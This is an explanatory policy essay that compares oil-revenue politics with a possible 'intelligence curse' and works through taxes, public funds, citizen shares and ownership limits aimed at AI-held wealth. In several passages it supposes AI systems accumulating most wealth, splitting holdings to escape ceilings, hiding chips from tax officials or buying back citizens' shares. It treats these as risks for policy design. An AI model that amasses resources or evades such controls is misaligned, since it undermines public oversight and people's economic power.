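Andersen, Hamang and Ross tested the reverse case by following 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were on average 9 points higher than expected from the general trend among these countries. For large producers that peaked after 1980, the rise was about 20 points, but there were only six of them. Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP in the first decade after the peak, and pro-democracy protests increased. Some other event could explain the rise in democracy scores, but it would have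 to have coincided with the peaks in many countries at different times.

Michael Ross co-wrote both studies, so other researchers' results matter. Ramsay's *Revisiting the Resource Curse* used natural disasters that move the world oil price, because they change a country's oil income for reasons unrelated to its politics. It found that oil income had an effect on democracy about as large as that of changes in GDP. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2014) combined the results of earlier research, covering 246 estimates from 29 studies according to *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015). It found that oil is associated with less democracy overall, but that the link varies considerably between regions and with countries' institutions.

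Some countries don't fit the pattern. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) concludes that Guyana's enormous oil discovery has not fundamentally changed its politics. The economic version of the curse, that resources slow growth, is also doubtful. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2015) examined 402 estimates and found only weak support for it.

The most important result for rich democracies, which Andersen and Ross take from other studies, is that oil income makes dictatorships last longer but has no effect on average in countries that are already democratic.

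### Norway, Alaska and two oil dictatorships

Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. It puts its oil revenue into a state-owned investment fund and spends only about 3% of the fund a year. In 2025 the fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Norwegians still pay high income and sales taxes, so their government continues to depend on them for revenue. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with strong democracies beforehand did not.

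Alaska set up its own fund in 1976 and has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, leaving $1,022 per person, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Two years later Alaskans elected a governor who had promised much larger payments. But the 2025 dividend was $1,000, because the legislature needed the money for public services and Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980.

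People in oil dictatorships depend heavily on their ruler's choices. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, where citizens couldn't vote the sultan out, deaths of young children still fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on welfare.

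### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to do to many countries what oil did to Equatorial Guinea. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that governments and companies will have less reason to invest in people they don't need. For example, a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still want human teachers.

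Drago and Laine suggest a warning sign that any finance ministry could track, which is the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If a rich country came to depend on AI companies about as much as those two countries depend on oil, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was beginning.

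The comparison works best for dictatorships, which could use AI income just as they use oil income. It is less convincing for established democracies, because oil has had no average effect on them. But every oil state, including Norway, has still needed people to work as tax inspectors, judges and soldiers, so none of the studies covers a government that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their work. Oil also runs out, which gave the 36 countries past their peak a chance to become more democratic, whereas AI income would probably keep growing.

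Who collects the income also matters. There was little sign of a resource curse while foreign companies kept much of the oil profit. A country whose AI companies paid hardly any tax would resemble those earlier oil producers, and its government would still need its citizens' taxes even as their wages disappeared. If the government taxed AI heavily to replace the wages, it would be in the position oil states reached in the 1970s, so the design of the tax matters as much as the rate.

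### How fast AI-held wealth could overtake the rest

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever starts richest, saves most and invests for the longest term. An AI allowed to own property would be good at saving and long-term investing, because it needn't eat, retire or leave its money to heirs who might squander it.

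Suppose AI systems own 0.1% of all wealth, partly through companies that no human owns, and their assets double every year while everyone else's grow by 3%. The ratio of AI-owned wealth to all other wealth starts at 1 to 999 and rises by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.94, each year. AI would own only about 9% of all wealth after seven years, but half after about 10.4 years (ln 999 ÷ ln 1.94).

If the government instead takes 10% of AI-held assets at the end of each year and spends the money, the assets grow by a factor of 1.8 a year (2 × 0.9), and AI's share reaches half after about 12.4 years. To keep that share constant, the tax would have to cut the assets' growth to 3% a year, which means taking 48.5% of them every year (1 − 1.03 ÷ 2).

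These rates are easier to judge as a share of the year's gain. If an AI's assets grow from $100 to $200, the 10% tax on the $200 takes $20, a fifth of the gain. The US federal tax on company profits is 21%, so something like today's rate would add two years. Holding AI's share constant would require taxing 97% of the gain.

The calculation assumes that the tax doesn't discourage growth, that the AI reinvests everything it keeps, that nobody hides assets and that the government's spending adds nothing to other people's wealth. It also assumes that AI-held assets go on doubling at the same pace, which matters a great deal:

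| Time for AI-held assets to double | AI owns half with no tax | AI owns half with a 10% tax | Tax that keeps its share constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.4 years | 12.4 years | 48.5% |
| 2 years | 21.8 years | 32.6 years | 27.2% |
| 5 years | 63 years | More than 1,800 years | 10.3% |

A legislature could tie the tax rate to how fast AI-held wealth is growing, because any fixed rate might prove either harsh or nearly useless.

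### Taxing AI capital and computing

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, recommend different taxes for two stages of automation. In the first, AI has replaced most workers but people still consume what the economy produces. They advise governments at this stage to rely mainly on consumption taxes, including taxes on the AI services people buy, and to be wary of taxing computing or robots because this would discourage useful investment.

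In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes. The motor factory might sell motors to a robot factory that sells it robots in return, with no consumer involved. A consumption tax would raise nothing from this trade, so the government would have to tax the machines, the computing or the companies' capital directly. Computing is comparatively easy to measure because it needs chips and electricity, but a tax on it would miss most of what a motor factory owns.

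Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which one AI owns all the capital. It spends part of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest, while people live on the tax. They compare the government's choice to deciding how much to harvest. A high tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. The best rate is

τ = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ−1)

Here G is the factor by which capital grows in a year before tax, β is how much people value next year's welfare compared with this year's, and σ is how willing they are to put off consumption in return for more later. With β at 0.96 and σ at 1, the rate is 4% however fast capital grows. If σ is 0.5, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, and capital grows by 20% a year, the rate is about 11%.

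If capital doubled every year, the same formula would give a tax rate of about 31%. Even at that tax rate, AI would own half of all wealth in the worked example after roughly 23 years. The model maximises what people consume and does not account for who holds power, so a government worried about power would need a higher rate.

Company taxes are a starting point, because they already fall on legal persons that aren't human. But companies can deduct interest and the wear on their machines, which exempts much of the ordinary return on capital. A system meant to tax AI wealth would have to include that return. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments have made changes this large before, such as introducing the income tax, though sometimes late.

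Each financial lever works differently depending on who owns the assets:

| Lever | A human owns the assets | A company with human shareholders owns them | An AI owns them, directly or through a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI capital | She pays, and may emigrate | It pays, and may build its next plant abroad | It pays if officials can seize its assets |
| Tax on computing | She pays through the price of AI services | It pays for its data centres or passes the cost on | It pays, unless it uses chips that officials can't find |
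| Public wealth fund | Her stake shrinks | The fund gains dividends and votes | The fund gains dividends, but votes only if shareholders can overrule the AI |
| Shares for citizens | Her stake shrinks, but she can buy more from her neighbours | Millions of people gain dividends and scattered votes | The AI may buy the shares back from people who need cash |
| Ceiling on AI ownership | No effect | No effect, even if an AI runs the company | It must give up whatever exceeds the ceiling |
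| Time limit without a human beneficiary | No effect | No effect while people hold the shares | It loses the assets when time runs out |

### Public funds and shares for citizens

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a $7 trillion public fund, financed by a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, paid in shares (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). An independent commission would manage the shares. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, including any that reach that level later, Newsday (2026) reported. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it in June, according to Columbia Gorge News.

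AI companies support milder versions. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that could pay its returns directly to citizens. The proposal leaves open how to finance the fund, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested a 2.5% tax on companies above a certain value, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

Keeping the shares makes a far greater difference than the tax rate alone would suggest. In the example where AI-held assets double every year, suppose the government collects its 10% tax in shares and keeps them. If the public's shares grow as fast as the AI's, AI never owns half of all wealth. Its share peaks in the thirteenth year at about 22%, when the public fund owns 63%, and then falls. Keeping the shares also matters for a one-time levy of 50%. If the government spent the proceeds, the levy would delay AI's reaching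 half of all wealth by only about a year. If it kept the shares, the fund would always own as much as the AI, so AI could never own more than half.

A fund this large could support a government the way oil revenue supports some resource-rich states, letting parliament pay for everything out of dividends and stop asking voters for taxes. The fund would also lose money whenever the government restrained companies that the fund owned. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want public investment partly as insurance against regulation. A commission independent of the government would help if its human members understood the companies well enough to vote against the AI systems managing them.

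LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues for collecting shares rather than cash, because shares bring influence over how companies behave. In the second-stage motor factory, which an AI runs for human shareholders, a fund with half the votes could help appoint directors and order them to hire engineers who can run the plant. The fund could do little in a company whose rules leave every decision to the AI.

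Governments could instead give the shares to citizens, an idea called universal basic capital. This spreads ownership more widely than a fund does, but people may sell their shares. In the early 1990s Russia gave nearly 150 million citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A law could forbid people from selling their AI shares, or let them sell only to other citizens up to a fixed limit. Owners who couldn't sell would still receive dividends, though they would need an organisation to combine their votes.

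### Ceilings and time limits on AI ownership

A complete ban on AI property is the simplest limit, but a legislature that allowed some ownership could set a ceiling. An AI could try to avoid its ceiling by splitting its property among many companies, so the law would have to add up everything under common control. An AI over the ceiling couldn't comply just by selling factories, because it would still hold the money from the sale. It would have to spend the excess, give it away or transfer it to a public fund.

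In the worked example, AI reaches a ceiling of 10% of all wealth after about seven years, and must then give up 48.5% of its assets every year to stay there. From then on, the ceiling is as severe as the tax that holds AI's share constant, but it has no effect in the first seven years, when AI-run firms are small and might be useful experiments.

Time limits already exist for some human property. American states take over abandoned bank accounts, typically after three to five years. A US private foundation that receives a large stake in a business generally has five years to reduce it. A similar rule could transfer assets to the public if no human had been entitled to the income from them for a set period. It would apply to the third-stage motor factory, where the chain of ownership leads from one AI-run company to another and never to a person.

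If industry doubles every year, only about 3% of its assets are more than five years old, so a five-year limit on each asset would miss nearly all of them. The limit should instead be measured for each owner, and should be a year or two at most. The law would also have to define what counts as a real beneficiary, because otherwise an AI could keep a factory by promising a pensioner one dollar a year.

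A gentler option is to require owners to pay out a minimum share of their wealth each year. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets annually, but Trammell and Patel point out that this rate would have little effect if returns were many times higher. They suggest that a spending requirement could stop rich people from accumulating wealth indefinitely. An AI could meet such a requirement by buying computing for its own purposes, so lawmakers would have to count only payments to people.

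### Owners who move their capital abroad

Trammell and Patel consider capital flight the main obstacle to taxing wealth in an automated economy. They infer this from how investors behave rather than from measurements. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and the first raises its tax. She can't easily move her existing factories, but she can build new ones in the second country. She would have twice as much there as in the first after about a decade if her return is 5% a year, and in less than a year if it is 100%. Many investors currently stay in high-tax countries for their skilled workers, whom robot factories don't need.

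International agreements would help, but the record is discouraging. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, but four years later the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from some of the tax's main rules. A country that grew rich by refusing to tax AI would be even harder to bring into an agreement, because it might soon be stronger than the countries threatening it with sanctions.

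A large market gives its government some leverage. According to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*, the Sanders bill covers certain foreign companies with significant business in the United States, so moving the head office abroad wouldn't always avoid the tax. A government could also make market access depend on payment. This leverage works against a company that sells motors to American customers, but not against AI-run factories abroad that trade only with one another.

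Owners can't escape taxes on land, mineral deposits and radio frequencies by moving these assets abroad. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for about 5% of world income, so these taxes alone couldn't do much to limit inequality.

### Taxes that slow useful growth

A tax that took 97% of AI's yearly gain would leave very little for new factories. In the worked example, AI-held assets would grow to 1,024 times their original size after ten years without tax, but to only 1.34 times with the tax, which holds AI's share constant. People would lose a great deal if the unbuilt factories would have made medicines and cheap housing.

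The loss is much smaller if the tax transfers shares and leaves the factories working. However, Hemel explains in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (2024) that although a tax on existing wealth can't change past decisions to save, people who expect another such tax will save less. Sanders's tax would apply to every new company that reached the sales threshold, so founders would know it was coming. Some might keep their companies small or start them elsewhere.

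Governments can also tax rents, the profits above what an investor needs to make a project worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood expect rents to grow if a few companies dominate AI. In principle, even a tax close to 100% on rents wouldn't discourage investment. But officials find it hard to tell a monopoly's profit from the reward for a risky bet that succeeded, so a very high rate would also discourage some useful investments.

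### Income without power

A generous payment doesn't give its recipients any say in how long it continues, as Alaskans found in 2016. A government with automated police would also have less reason to fear a revolt, and that fear is what helped Omanis. A constitutional right to a fixed share of the fund's income would be harder to take away, as long as courts could enforce it.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful than Drago and Laine. They argue that while democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier, because a government would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage work. They also doubt that people need jobs to hold power. Just as people go to the gym now that work no longer gives them exercise, a society could deliberately preserve people's political influence after work stops providing it. They prefer to do this by spreading ownership of capital itself, since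 otherwise the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds.

Citizens would have more influence if AI income were paid to them first and the government had to tax it back. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian made a similar proposal for Nigeria's oil revenue in 2003. Suppose every adult received $20,000 from the fund and paid $6,000 of it in tax. They would end up with the same amount as if the government had kept the $6,000 and sent them $14,000, but politicians would have to ask for the $6,000, and people would notice if the tax rose.

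This arrangement depends on a law that the government could change, so it would be safer to adopt it while AI income is still small and the state still needs its citizens' taxes. A rule sending the first $10 per person directly to citizens would look trivial, but legislators would find it easier to pass before the government comes to rely on the money.
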